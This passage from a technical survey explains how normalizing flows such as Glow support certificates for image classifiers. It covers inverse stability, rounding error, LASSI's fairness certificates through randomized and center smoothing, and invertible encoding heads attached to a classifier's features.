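Glow's inverse is exact for practical purposes on images like those it was trained on. The typical error is small enough that rounding the reconstruction to whole gray levels, which are 0.0039 apart, recovers the original file. Glow also reconstructs the house numbers almost perfectly, which fits Yüksel and colleagues' success in using a CIFAR-10 flow on them. But it gave no finite reconstruction for more than a third of the pictures in Tiny ImageNet, even though they are ordinary photographs. The Residual Flow never failed in this way, although it was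 much less precise on CIFAR-10. It has no formula for its inverse and approximates it by repeated correction, which probably explains much of the remaining error.

A test on faces is more worrying for certification. Behrmann and colleagues trained three flows on CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels, reducing the pixel values to 32 levels and adding random noise to fill the gaps between levels. Starting from a training image, they searched within this noise range, about four gray levels out of 255 in either direction, for the input with the largest reconstruction error. The flow could have received any input in that range during training. For an affine flow, the search found inputs that looked the same as the original photograph but decoded to invalid values (NaN, "not a number"). An affine flow with s restricted to between 0.5 and 1 also failed. The Residual Flow's reconstructions had visible errors,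 but these disappeared when the inverse ran for more iterations. The comparison slightly favors the Residual Flow, because limited memory restricted the search to a five-iteration version of its inverse.

Restricting s only partly solves the problem. If just 24 layers each halve a number, the inverse must multiply it by 2²⁴, or about 17 million, which uses up the precision of a 32-bit floating-point number.

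Instability in G, the exploding inverse, matters most for a certificate through a flow because the verifier has to bound G(Z). Where G is very steep, even a tiny latent set Z decodes to a wide range of images, so the bounds become useless even without rounding error.

### Remedies and newer measurements

The simplest remedy is to use only additive layers. In another experiment on CIFAR-10, Behrmann and colleagues decoded codes drawn from the base distribution and found that an affine flow was unstable on them, while an additive flow and one with restricted s were stable. The stable flows modelled test images about as well as the affine one, needing 3.55 bits per pixel value (additive) and 3.50 (restricted s), against 3.51 for the affine flow. However, additive layers also had exploding inverses when trained only against a discriminator, as in a GAN.

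Limiting the slope of t, or using Residual Flows, guarantees a limit on the slope of the whole inverse. But the layers' limits multiply, so over dozens of layers the guarantee is usually far too loose for a certificate. Adding a penalty during training takes less computation. The penalty compares how far nearby inputs move apart in each direction and discourages steep slopes around the training images. For invertible classifiers on CIFAR-10, it reduced the reconstruction error from infinity to 0.00096 without loss of accuracy, and training took 1.26 times as long when the penalty was applied at every tenth step. It gives no guarantee for images far from the training data.

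More recent results are consistent with this. *Lossless Latent Diffusion Models* (2026) compares flows as encoders for another generator. A NICE flow, which is additive, reconstructed images perfectly, while the reconstruction entry for a RealNVP flow is NaN. The paper doesn't give the cause, but the RealNVP model's image-quality score is also NaN, so its training may have failed entirely. In *Normalizing Flow Maps*, Ruscio, Hitge and colleagues (2026) proposed a new flow that is exactly invertible in theory, but found that it can lose this property in practice. They restored it by adding noise to the training images, gradually reducing the noise, and then running the model with 64-bit numbers.

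Sometimes users give up exactness for speed. Autoregressive flows, the type behind later models such as TARFlow, compute each part of the image from the parts before it, so their exact inverse is slow. *Accelerating Inference of Discrete Autoregressive Normalizing Flows by Selective Jacobi Decoding* (2025) computes many parts at once and corrects them over a few rounds. On CIFAR-10, the mean squared difference between original and reconstruction was 0.00636, which the paper calls virtually negligible. That is too large to neglect in a certificate, because it corresponds to about 0.08 per pixel value, or ten gray levels if values run from −1 to 1 and twenty if they run from 0 to 1. The VAEs of Hanspal and Lomuscio had errors of six to nine gray levels, though on faces. A flow therefore has an advantage over a VAE only if the system runs the exact inverse.

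*Embracing the chaos* (Xu and Campbell, 2023) reports a more reassuring result, though not for images. It compared flows in 64-bit arithmetic with the same flows at 2,048 bits. The error grew exponentially with the number of layers, and in two test cases it was as large as the distribution itself after fewer than 100 layers. Yet the samples and densities were still accurate enough to use. Xu and Campbell attribute this to "shadowing", which means that an exact path starting at a slightly different point often lies near the computed path through the layers. That is enough for statistics, where one starting point is as good as another. For coverage, it means that the computed code may belong almost exactly to an image very close to the photograph rather than to the photograph itself.

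### Pixels are whole numbers

The formulas ignore the fact that ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, which makes the possible images isolated points. A flow trained directly on these points could raise the likelihood of its training images without limit by placing ever narrower peaks of density on them. Kingma and Dhariwal therefore add random noise to every pixel value, between zero and the distance to the next level. This turns each stored image into a small cube, and the flow learns to spread probability over the cubes. *Distilling Normalizing Flows* (2025) describes adding noise as the common practice.

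E accepts any list of real numbers, so it can encode the photograph's whole gray levels. But G decodes the photograph's latent neighbors to values such as 131.37, which an 8-bit file cannot store, so saving the picture rounds them.

In the two-pixel example with an exact inverse, the certified segment has z2 = 0.2 and z1 between 0.8 and 1.2, and it decodes to the images (z1, 0.2 + 0.4·z1). Suppose a file can store only multiples of 0.1. At z1 = 0.9 the decoded image is (0.9, 0.56), which rounds to (0.9, 0.6). The rounded image has the code (0.9, 0.24), which is off the segment. Rounding also moves the images at z1 = 0.8, 1.1 and 1.2 off the segment. The certificate therefore covers only one image that a file can store, the photograph (1.0, 0.6).

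A segment through the code of a real photograph has the same problem, because it decodes to a curve in a 3,072-dimensional space, which will almost never meet another point of the grid. A ball of codes can contain some storable images, but rounding may still move an image near the ball's edge outside it.

One can repair this by extending the proof to every image whose pixel values are all within half a gray level of those in a decoded image. This is a simple derivation rather than a published method. It resembles the pixel ball around a VAE's reconstruction, but the distances are much smaller. For a 64 × 64 color image, rounding moves the picture by at most 0.22 in total, whereas the reconstruction error is about 2.8 for the face decoders of Hanspal and Lomuscio. Existing methods can readily prove robustness to changes of this size on small images, although combining it with a proof through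 a flow enlarges the set to verify.

Ruscio and colleagues report that the best-performing flows train on images with substantial Gaussian noise, generate noisy images, and then remove the noise in a separate step. In their test on handwritten digits, a flow trained without noise produced visibly poor samples. The denoising step is not guaranteed to be invertible. If a verifier includes it in the generator, encoding a photograph and decoding the result returns a denoised version of the photograph, which reintroduces reconstruction error.

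### A proof about numbers and a proof about a program

Most certificates assume exact real arithmetic, but the classifier that labels a photograph rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two easily confused kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, which verifiers achieve by rounding their bounds outward. It is practically sound if its bounds contain the output the deployed program computes, on hardware that may add numbers in a varying order.

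The order of operations matters because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can differ after rounding. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of the operations and change their behavior accordingly. Such networks could mislead every verifier the team tested. Because they were designed to do this, the result doesn't show how often an ordinary classifier would violate its certificate.

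Rounding can also remove properties of ordinary functions that a proof relies on. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1). Mathematically, it never decreases as x grows, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286. They also tested eight general software verification tools on neural network code. On 912 problems with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, the tools gave a correct answer in 11 percent of cases on average and a wrong one in 3 percent. None could reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The middle layer of a single inner network in Glow has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights, and the CIFAR-10 model has 96 such networks, so these tools are far from being able to prove properties of Glow's running code.

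Some rounding errors do not invalidate the certificate. If the classifier f works on pixels, the deployed system runs only f, and the flow appears only in the proof. Rounding in f is harmless if it is too small to move the certified score across the decision boundary. In the two-pixel example, the score is at least 0.08, and 32-bit rounding changes it by less than a millionth. For a deep classifier, someone has to derive a bound on the rounding error and add it to the required margin.

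Rounding error in the flow can leave the photograph outside the certified set. The verifier builds Z around the computed code, which differs from the true code E(x) by an error δ. If Z is a ball with a radius larger than δ, it still contains E(x), and the photograph is covered however steep the inverse is. A segment has no width, so the true code will usually lie beside it. The nearest image in the certified set can then be as far as L·δ from the photograph, which is a large distance if the inverse explodes. Thin latent sets are the easiest to verify, but they depend most on the stability of the flow.

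Additive coupling layers can avoid this error. Behrmann and colleagues point out that these layers have an exact inverse even on a computer if they use fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the decimal point. Adding t and subtracting it again are then whole-number operations, which introduce no rounding error. The inner network may still round, provided that it returns the same t in both directions. This needs checking on hardware that changes the order of additions from run to run.

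## LASSI: a certificate around a real face

LASSI, by Peychev and colleagues, uses Glow to build a certificate around a real photograph of a face. The certificate concerns whether a prediction such as "smiling" stays the same when one attribute of the face, such as skin tone, changes. The goal is individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people alike. Two faces count as similar if they differ only in the chosen attribute. Fairness affects the certificate only by determining which images it covers.

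LASSI labels a photograph in three stages. Glow's encoder E turns the photograph into a code, a network R turns the code into a second list of numbers called the representation, and a classifier C predicts the label from the representation. R and C are separate so that one organization can publish fair representations and others can train classifiers on them for their own tasks. The certificate therefore has two halves. The first bounds how far the representation can move when the attribute changes, and the second shows that a movement within that bound doesn't change the predicted label.

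### A segment with the photograph in the middle

The latent set for a photograph x is the segment

E(x) + t·a, with t running from −ε to ε,

where a is the attribute direction and ε limits the size of the change. For a 64 × 64 color image, E(x) and a each contain 12,288 numbers. The direction comes from labeled faces:

a = (average code of the faces with pale skin) − (average code of the other faces).

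Kingma and Dhariwal edited faces with such directions in the Glow paper. *Entropy-Informed Weighting Channel Normalizing Flow for Deep Generative Models* (2024) does the same with a later flow and shows rows of edited faces with the original photograph in the middle. The original can appear in the row because the flow has an exact inverse, so t = 0 gives the code E(x), which decodes to x.

The difference of averages includes everything that distinguishes the two groups of faces in the dataset. Suppose a code has only two numbers, one for pale skin and one for smiling, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. If 60 percent of the pale faces smile and 50 percent of the others do, the direction is (1, 0.1). Moving a face along it by t = 1 changes the skin tone and also adds a tenth of a smile. A smile detector that reacts to this extra tenth is working correctly, but the certificate counts a changed label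 as unfair.

### Randomized smoothing: a vote among noisy copies

LASSI certifies its classifier by randomized smoothing, which Wong and Kolter also used. The smoothed classifier adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times and returns the label that the original classifier predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard guarantee for this method in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

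Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p under this noise, with p above one half. The smoothed classifier then returns the same label for every input closer than

σ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with p. Cohen and colleagues show that its decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the direction in which the input moves. If the input moves a distance d towards this boundary, the winning label's share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than the radius. The share falls no faster for any other classifier consistent with p, so the guarantee holds without any knowledge of the network beyond p. Certifying a larger radius would require more knowledge, because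 the worst classifier changes its label once the input moves further than the radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most frequent label.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often this label appears.
3. Compute a lower limit for p that is wrong with a probability of at most 0.001.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

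The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the lower limit for p is 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ.

### Center smoothing: the same idea for a list of numbers

A vote does not work for the network R, because its output is a list of numbers and two noisy copies are unlikely to give exactly the same list. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) replaces the most frequent output with a central one. Given a maximum change ε to the input, its procedure computes a limit on how far the smoothed output can move.

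In LASSI, the input to vary is t. For a given photograph, the function g(t) = R(E(x) + t·a) gives the representation at each point of the segment, and the noise can go into t alone. The steps are as follows, with the default sample sizes of Kumar and Goldstein:

1. Draw 10,000 noisy values of t around 0 and compute g for each. Choose the output with the smallest median distance to all the others as the center.
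2. Draw a fresh batch and check that a ball around the center, with the median distance as its radius, contains about half of the new outputs. If it contains too few, abstain.
3. Draw a million more outputs and find the radius R̂ of a larger ball around the same center, which must contain a share of them slightly above Φ(Φ⁻¹(½ + Δ) + ε/σ). Here Δ is a small allowance for sampling error, and σ is the spread of the noise.
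4. Return 3R̂ as the limit on how far the center can move.

With ε = σ and Δ = 0.05, the larger ball must contain about 87 percent of the outputs. The inequality behind randomized smoothing guarantees that it still contains more than half of the outputs after the input moves by ε. A second ball, around the center for the moved input, contains about half of those outputs. The two shares add up to more than one, so the balls overlap, and the distance between their centers is at most the sum of their radii. The second radius is at most 2R̂, because the smallest median distance can be up to twice the radius of the best possible ball. The centers are therefore at most 3R̂ apart.

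The procedure fails for any network when the ratio ε/σ is too large. At a ratio of 4, the required share plus the allowance for sampling error exceeds 100 percent. Increasing the noise σ lowers the ratio but spreads the outputs further apart, which makes R̂ larger.

### Comparing the two distances

Let d_cs be the limit from center smoothing and d_rs the radius within which the smoothed classifier's label is constant around the photograph's smoothed representation. LASSI certifies the photograph if

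d_cs < d_rs.

Suppose, for example, that the representation is a single number, g(t) = 0.1·t, and that ε and the spread of the noise in t are both 1. The noisy outputs have a spread of 0.1 around 0, and 87 percent of them lie within about 0.152. The limit d_cs is three times this, or 0.456. If the classifier returns "smiling" for at least 90 percent of noisy representations with a spread of 0.5, d_rs is 0.64. This is larger than d_cs, so the photograph gets a certificate.

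If the share is only 80 percent, d_rs is 0.42 and the test fails. But the representation moves by only 0.1 between t = 0 and t = 1, so the label is constant on the segment in this case too. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the label changes. Kumar and Goldstein get the factor of 3 from a simple approximation that works for any distance, and they note that better approximations exist for particular distances.

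Training can make d_cs smaller. For each training face, LASSI searches the face's segment for a point whose representation is far from the face's own, and adjusts R to reduce that distance. It also trains for accuracy, because a network that gave every face the same representation would pass any fairness test.

### Where the proof needs the exact inverse

The main theorem of Peychev and colleagues concerns the complete model, which applies E, the smoothed R and the smoothed C in turn. It states that if the test succeeds for x, the model gives x and every image in the decoded set the same label, with a stated confidence. The proof takes an arbitrary image x′ from the decoded set and proceeds in four steps:

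1. Since x′ is in the decoded set, x′ = G(E(x) + t·a) for some t between −ε and ε.
2. Since E inverts G exactly, E(x′) = E(x) + t·a. The code of x′ is therefore on the segment.
3. By center smoothing, the smoothed representations of x and x′ are at most d_cs apart.
4. Since d_cs < d_rs, the smoothed classifier gives both representations the same label.

The second step, the code round trip, uses bijectivity, the one-to-one correspondence between codes and images.

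The four steps do not use the image round trip, but without it the other images in the set would be variations of a reconstruction rather than of the real image. Glow satisfies both identities, apart from rounding error.

The one-number variational autoencoder from the discussion of GenProve shows how the proof fails without an exact inverse. Its encoder multiplies the image by 0.949, and its decoder multiplies the code by 0.949, so the image 1.0 has the code 0.949. If the latent set runs from 0.909 to 0.989 and the classifier returns "smiling" for every code above 0.9, then every code in the set gets that label, and the certificate is valid as a statement about codes.

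The decoded images run from about 0.863 to 0.939. If the model receives one of these images, it multiplies it by 0.949 again and gets a code between 0.819 and 0.891. These codes are all below 0.9, so the model labels every decoded variation "not smiling", even though it labels the original image "smiling" and the certificate guarantees that the labels match. None of the variations has a code inside the set that the verifier examined.

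A larger latent set could fix this example, but someone would first have to prove a bound on how far a code can move when the autoencoder decodes and re-encodes it. A flow is invertible, so that distance is always zero, and the verifier doesn't have to analyze the generator or the encoder.

### What the confidence refers to

Peychev and colleagues allow a failure probability of 0.01 for center smoothing and 0.001 for randomized smoothing. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 0.011, whether or not the failures are independent, so the combined confidence is at least 98.9 percent.

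This figure applies to the random noise drawn while certifying one photograph. If LASSI certifies 306 photographs, it allows up to 3.4 false certificates on average. Peychev and colleagues looked for false certificates by checking the labels at both ends of the certified segments. In 8 of 150 runs, one certified face had a different label at an end of its segment. This is far fewer than the stated confidence allows, although checking the ends can't detect a label that changes only in between.

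The 98.9 percent confidence applies to an ideal smoothed model that no program computes exactly, so it also leaves out errors that a deployed system can make on a variation x′. The system has to draw new noise and compute a new center for x′. Kumar and Goldstein's proof assumes that this center is good, but their procedure guarantees this only with a probability of 99.5 percent. The final vote on x′ can also go wrong, with a probability of 0.1 percent at the usual setting. Subtracting these published failure probabilities from 98.9 percent leaves at least a 98.3 percent chance that the system's result for one particular variation agrees with the certificate, and the system may also abstain.

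Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, call the statistical guarantees of LASSI and a related method "much weaker" than deterministic ones. The deterministic methods they mean use integer programming and require fairness for every possible input. According to the paper, these methods only work for networks with a few dozen hidden neurons, and training one with 32 hidden neurons can take up to 12 hours on a machine with several graphics cards. LASSI makes a much smaller claim because it certifies one photograph at a time, but it does this for a model that takes whole photographs as input.

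Wicker and colleagues propose a faster deterministic method that encloses all similar inputs in a box and passes the box through the network by bound propagation. For LASSI's segment, their formula would let each latent number vary independently by up to ε times the corresponding entry of a. With two latent numbers, a = (1, 1) and ε = 1, the segment is the diagonal of a square, and the box is the whole square. With 12,288 latent numbers, the box contains a huge range of codes unrelated to skin tone, so the bounds would probably be too wide to prove anything.

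Following the segment exactly, as GenProve does, would avoid this. Once the exact inverse has placed the codes of all variations on the segment, only R and C remain to be verified. If they consist of affine maps and rectifiers, the verifier can prove the label of the unsmoothed model with no chance of sampling error. GenProve's growing number of pieces is also less of a problem, because the path does not go through a generator. This argument follows from the definitions, and Peychev and colleagues did not test it. Exact verification would require access to both networks at once, whereas LASSI lets the publisher of the representation certify its half before anyone has trained a classifier.

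### The classifier that gets the certificate

The certified model begins with Glow's encoder, so LASSI can't certify an existing classifier f that takes pixels as input. The user has to replace f with a new classifier that takes Glow codes as input, and the certificate doesn't apply to f.

Applying randomized smoothing to the classifier of codes h(z) = f(G(z)) doesn't certify f. Smoothing certifies the label that wins a vote among noisy codes, and f can label the photograph differently. Because E is an exact inverse of G, h(E(x)) equals f(x) for every image, so a proof that h is constant on the segment would prove that f is constant on the images G generates from the segment. For that proof, a verifier would have to compute bounds for all of G's outputs on the segment and then for f, and Glow's affine coupling layers make this difficult.

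Replacing the classifier also reduces accuracy. Peychev and colleagues found that a ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, reached 90.9 percent accuracy on pixels, while a classifier on Glow codes reached 87.2 percent. The codes contain all the information in the image, so the loss must come from the difficulty of using it. Image classifiers rely on neighboring pixels being related, and Glow's layers mix and rearrange the values in ways that aren't designed to help a classifier. A better classifier of codes might close part of the gap.

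This arrangement saves computation because the noise enters after the encoder. Glow runs only once per photograph, and the many noisy copies pass only through R and C. Peychev and colleagues report up to 6 seconds per image. On a single graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds for a small CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for a larger photograph, because each of the 100,000 copies had to pass through an entire image classifier. Kumar and Goldstein needed one to three minutes per example. The tasks and networks differ, so these times give only a rough comparison.

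Six seconds is fast enough to audit a test set but too slow for video. *LipSim* (2023) objects to randomized smoothing in general on similar grounds, saying that the computation needed for each prediction and the probabilistic certificate make it hard to use in real time. But an ordinary prediction needs far fewer copies than a certificate. Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds for a large photograph with 100 copies.

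*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) removes the repeated passes by calculating an approximate distribution of labels under the noise. This could speed up the second half of LASSI's test, but center smoothing would still require samples. An error in the approximation could also make d_rs too large, and the certificate might then be false.

### Results on faces

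The main experiments use 312 test photographs from CelebA at 64 × 64 pixels. Peychev and colleagues compared three ways of training the networks that follow Glow, with "smiling" as the label and pale skin as the attribute. Plain training uses only the original faces. Augmentation adds faces from each original's segment and gives them the original's label. LASSI also pulls together the representations of faces on each segment.

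| Training | Photographs with a certificate |
|---|---|
| Plain | 0.6% |
| Augmentation | 12.2% |
| LASSI | 98.0% |

All three reached about 86 percent accuracy, so the extra training barely reduced accuracy on this task. Each photograph is a real test image and lies exactly in the middle of its certified segment, which was not possible with any of the autoencoders or GANs in the earlier experiments.

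The test can fail even when the label is constant, as in the example with a true movement of 0.1, so the low figure for plain training doesn't mean that labels changed for 99.4 percent of the faces. Augmentation teaches the classifier to give the right label along the segment but doesn't require the representations to be close together, which is what center smoothing measures. The difference between 12.2 and 98.0 percent therefore shows mainly that LASSI makes models easier to certify, and doesn't establish how much it changes their behavior.

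A certified label can also be wrong. At 86 percent accuracy, 14 percent of the photographs have a wrong label, but only 2 percent lack a certificate. If both figures refer to the same photographs, at least 12 percent have a wrong label that is certified to stay the same for every skin tone on the segment. This still satisfies individual fairness, which requires similar people to get the same label, whether or not it is correct. A robustness figure would count only the certified photographs with a correct label, which make up at least 84 percent of the total.

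At 128 × 128 pixels, the certified rate for pale skin fell to 70.6 percent. The code has 49,152 numbers, four times as many as at 64 × 64, which may make it harder for R to keep the whole segment close together while preserving what the classifier needs. The result at 64 × 64 pixels therefore may not carry over to photographs of ordinary size. The exact inverse covers the photograph at any resolution, but it does not make d_cs small.

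### Real variations away from the segment

As with GenProve's turning head, a real variation may have a code off the segment. Even if two real photographs show people who differ only in skin tone, Glow's training does not ensure that a straight step along the vector a leads from one photograph's code to the other's.

The two-pixel flow from the beginning shows how easily a real variation can miss the segment. Its encoder is E(x1, x2) = (x1, x2 − 0.4·x1), so the image (1.0, 0.6) has the code (1.0, 0.2). If the attribute direction is (1, 0), only the first latent number varies along the segment. If more light makes both pixels 10 percent brighter, the new image (1.1, 0.66) has the code (1.1, 0.22), which lies 0.02 above the segment. The certificate doesn't apply to this image, even though an attribute direction for lighting should describe this kind of change.

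An exact inverse at least makes this error measurable. If x̃ is a real variation of x, the closest point on the line through E(x) in the direction a has

t = (E(x̃) − E(x))·a / (a·a),

where the dot between two lists means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. In the example, t is 0.1, and the remaining difference is (0, 0.02). With a lossy encoder, a difference of this kind could be an error in the codes, or two different images could share a code and appear to match. With a flow, it corresponds to an actual difference between the images.

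Nobody has pairs of photographs that differ only in skin tone. Peychev and colleagues therefore used 3D Shapes, a dataset of computer-generated pictures of a single object in a room. Six factors determine each picture, including the object's shape, its color and the orientation of the scene. The dataset contains every combination of factor values, so it includes the true versions of each picture with other orientations. They used orientation as the attribute, trained LASSI as before, and compared the certificates with the model's labels on the true versions.

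LASSI certified 81.3 percent of the test pictures. The label changed on at least one true version for 0.3 percent, none of which were certified. At least 18.4 percent kept the same label on all true versions but were not certified, which fits the earlier observation that the test is conservative.

The result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the model was almost never inconsistent. If the test used about as many pictures as the one on faces, 0.3 percent would be a single picture. That picture would have an almost 19 percent chance of lacking a certificate even if certificates had nothing to do with true orientations. A model with more inconsistent labels would have tested the certificates more rigorously.

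The scenes are also much simpler than faces. Orientation is one of six independent factors and takes only a few values, so a flow trained on every combination has a good chance of finding a clean direction for it. In CelebA, skin tone varies with lighting, makeup and camera, and the label "pale skin" depends on someone's judgment. The test compares labels and doesn't establish that the codes of the true versions lie on the segment. Certificates and labels could therefore agree for other reasons, such as the task being easy at any orientation.

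In a later paper, *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing*, Dorner, Peychev and colleagues (2022) write that LASSI and similar methods need a known similarity measure of a specific form, which is not always available. For text, they automatically generated pairs of sentences that differ in the demographic group mentioned, and asked paid workers whether a filter for toxic comments should treat both sentences the same. The workers said it should for more than 75 percent of the pairs, but the automatic method also produced some pairs that they rejected.

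Researchers could ask people the same question about faces by showing them a photograph and the images at the two ends of its segment. From the answers, researchers could learn whether Glow changes anything besides skin tone, such as the apparent age or the smile. They couldn't learn which real variations are missing from the segment, because the only variations people would see are those Glow produced from it.

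## An invertible encoding head: certifying from the network's own features

LASSI certifies a new classifier of Glow codes, not one already in use. Hanspal and Lomuscio keep the existing classifier and attach a small invertible network to its inner layers. Their method doesn't need a flow for whole images, and the proof doesn't include the decoder.

### From features to codes and back

The early layers F of a deep classifier f turn an image x into a list of numbers called features. The last layers, the task head H, turn the features into a label, so f(x) = H(F(x)). Hanspal and Lomuscio cut the classifier at one of its later layers and attach an encoding head e, an invertible network that maps the features to a latent code of the same length, so the code of x is E(x) = e(F(x)). In the main experiments, they train the encoding head as part of a VAE, together with a decoder that turns codes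 back into images.

The verifier takes a latent set Z around E(x), runs it backwards through the encoding head to get features, and runs those through the task head. The certificate has the form

for every z in Z, H(e⁻¹(z)) = c.

The certificate involves neither the decoder nor F. It covers any image x′ whose code lies in Z, because inverting the encoding head recovers the image's features exactly, since e⁻¹(e(F(x′))) = F(x′). The certified label is therefore H(F(x′)), which is f(x′). The original photograph is covered because Z contains its code by construction.

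F can discard any amount of the image without invalidating this argument, because the task head also receives only the features, so two photographs with the same features get the same label from f. Only the step between features and codes needs an exact inverse. The certified set consists of all images whose codes lie in Z, whether or not the decoder can generate them.

In the two-pixel example, let F compute the score x2 − 0.5·x1 as its only feature, let H check its sign, and let e(h) = 2h + 1. The photograph (1.0, 0.6) has the feature 0.1 and the code 1.2. If Z runs from 1.1 to 1.3, the features run from 0.05 to 0.15, so every label is positive. The certified set is a strip of the plane. It contains the second exposure (1.0, 0.61), which lay outside the segment built with the flow, and excludes the reconstruction (1.069, 0.428), whose label is negative. It also contains (0.2, 0.2), a much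 darker picture with the same feature as the photograph.

Z can also contain codes that belong to no image. If F ends in a rectifier, for example, no image has a negative feature, but e⁻¹ may return one. Any certificate is still valid despite these extra codes, though they can make a proof fail.

### Segment, axis and region

The latent set can be a segment, an axis set or a region set. The segment joins the codes of two photographs, as in GenProve, but here the certificate covers the photographs themselves, not just their reconstructions. In Hanspal and Lomuscio's formula, α, the position between the two codes, has a separate value for each latent coordinate. This describes a box with the two codes at opposite corners, although they call it a path. A proof for the box would be stronger, since the box contains the segment.

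An axis set varies only the latent numbers that training has tied to one attribute or one kind of movement. Each number stays within ε of the photograph's own value and within the range common in the data. An axis set requires only one photograph, and the dataset doesn't have to contain other versions of it. A region set lets every latent number vary by up to ε.

No layer can undo the random noise in a VAE's codes, so the sets range over the encoder's means and spreads instead.

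A normalizing flow could replace the VAE only if F had as many outputs as inputs, which is rare in image classifiers. The method therefore uses one idea from flows, the exact inverse, and applies it to a few dozen or a few hundred features instead of thousands of pixel values.

### Two designs for the head

The first design alternates fully connected layers with invertible activation functions. Each fully connected layer multiplies its input by a square matrix. The matrix has an inverse unless one of its singular values, the factors by which it stretches space in different directions, is zero. Very small singular values also cause problems. If one is 0.001, the inverse multiplies errors in that direction by 1,000. Hanspal and Lomuscio therefore check the singular values after training. Most verifiers support this design, and it is the easier one to train.

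The second design uses affine coupling layers, which are invertible by construction, but their inverse, as in Glow, divides one varying number by another. Hanspal and Lomuscio use the verifier VeriNet, which is based on linear programming and needs straight-line bounds on every operation. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Adaptive Refinement and Adversarial Search* derives such bounds for S-shaped functions of a single number, such as the sigmoid, but standard verifiers did not support the coupling layer's division.

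The simplified layer replaces the scale s with a trained list of constants and the shift t with a fully connected layer. Its inverse is then an affine map, because it only subtracts a weighted sum and divides by constants. However, the layer can express no more than a fully connected layer, and it is harder to train. This mattered little in practice, because a head with a single layer was enough for good reconstructions.

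### Turning heads with and without a decoder

The main comparison uses CelebA faces at 64 × 64 pixels and a classifier that predicts gender with 92 percent accuracy. Each of 100 queries tests whether the label stays the same between a face and its mirror image. The first three rows of the table show results for the older approach, which passes the latent set through a decoder and then the whole classifier. The other rows show results for an encoding head at four different cuts, where a longer code means an earlier cut.

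| Method | Activations to verify | Proved safe | Unsafe | Undecided | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 | 6.8 s |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| ResNet-18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
| Head, 32 latent numbers | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 s |
| Head, 64 latent numbers | 192 | 94 | 6 | 0 | 0.5 s |
| Head, 192 latent numbers | 576 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 1.1 s |
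| Head, 392 latent numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |

Verification is faster because the verifier has far fewer activations to handle. The speedup persists at higher resolution. At 128 × 128 pixels, with a larger classifier, the heads gave 95 or 96 proofs at 0.4 to 1.9 seconds each, while the tiny decoder gave 59 at 32.8 seconds each. For traffic signs and computer-generated objects, with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 as classifiers, the verifier proved between 92 and 96 of 100 queries.

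One of the heads at 128 × 128 pixels had a reconstruction error of 0.23 per pixel value, or about 29 gray levels, yet 95 of its queries were safe. The error affects only the pictures a person might look at to see what Z contains. If the proof included a decoder, an error that large would cast doubt on every result.

The success rates are harder to compare than the times. The tiny decoder left no query undecided, and for each of its 39 failures the verifier found a decoded face with the wrong label, so the failures aren't due to loose bounds. Some of those images may be too blurred to classify, but others may show a real weakness of the classifier on half-turned faces. Hanspal and Lomuscio also ran a separate gradient search for wrong labels. Accuracy under this attack was 64 to 69 percent through the decoders and 87 to 91 percent through the encoding heads. So the classifier plus decoder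 does fail more often, and the higher success rate of the encoding heads partly reflects an easier question.

The question is easier because so little of the classifier is left to verify. The classifier has about 6,000 rectifiers, but the proof for the shortest code involves only one layer with 64 activations. If e⁻¹ and H were both affine up to the final choice of the highest score, a straight segment of codes would give a straight segment of features, and the features that receive a given label would form a convex set. If two photographs had the same label, everything between them would too, so running the classifier on the two photographs would be enough. The actual heads are not quite this simple, and a box of codes would still need a proof. Even so, the 99 successes in the table are weaker evidence of robustness than the 91 from the earliest cut.

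Even with the small heads, the verifier could prove very little about regions. With 32 latent numbers, the largest ε it could verify was 0.01, and it succeeded at that size on fewer than 10 percent of queries. Hanspal and Lomuscio's illustrations of region sets use an ε of 0.1 or 0.3.

### Counterexamples that disappear

When a proof fails, the verifier returns a code z* in Z for which H(e⁻¹(z*)) is the wrong label. The decoder G turns z* into a picture, and Hanspal and Lomuscio count the counterexample as valid only if f also mislabels that picture. Only 34 percent were valid on CelebA, compared with 85 percent on traffic signs and 70 percent on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

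The others disappear because the decoder is not an exact inverse of the encoder. Re-encoding G(z*) gives a somewhat different code, which may lie on the other side of the decision boundary. If no image encodes to z*, even a perfect decoder could not produce one that does.

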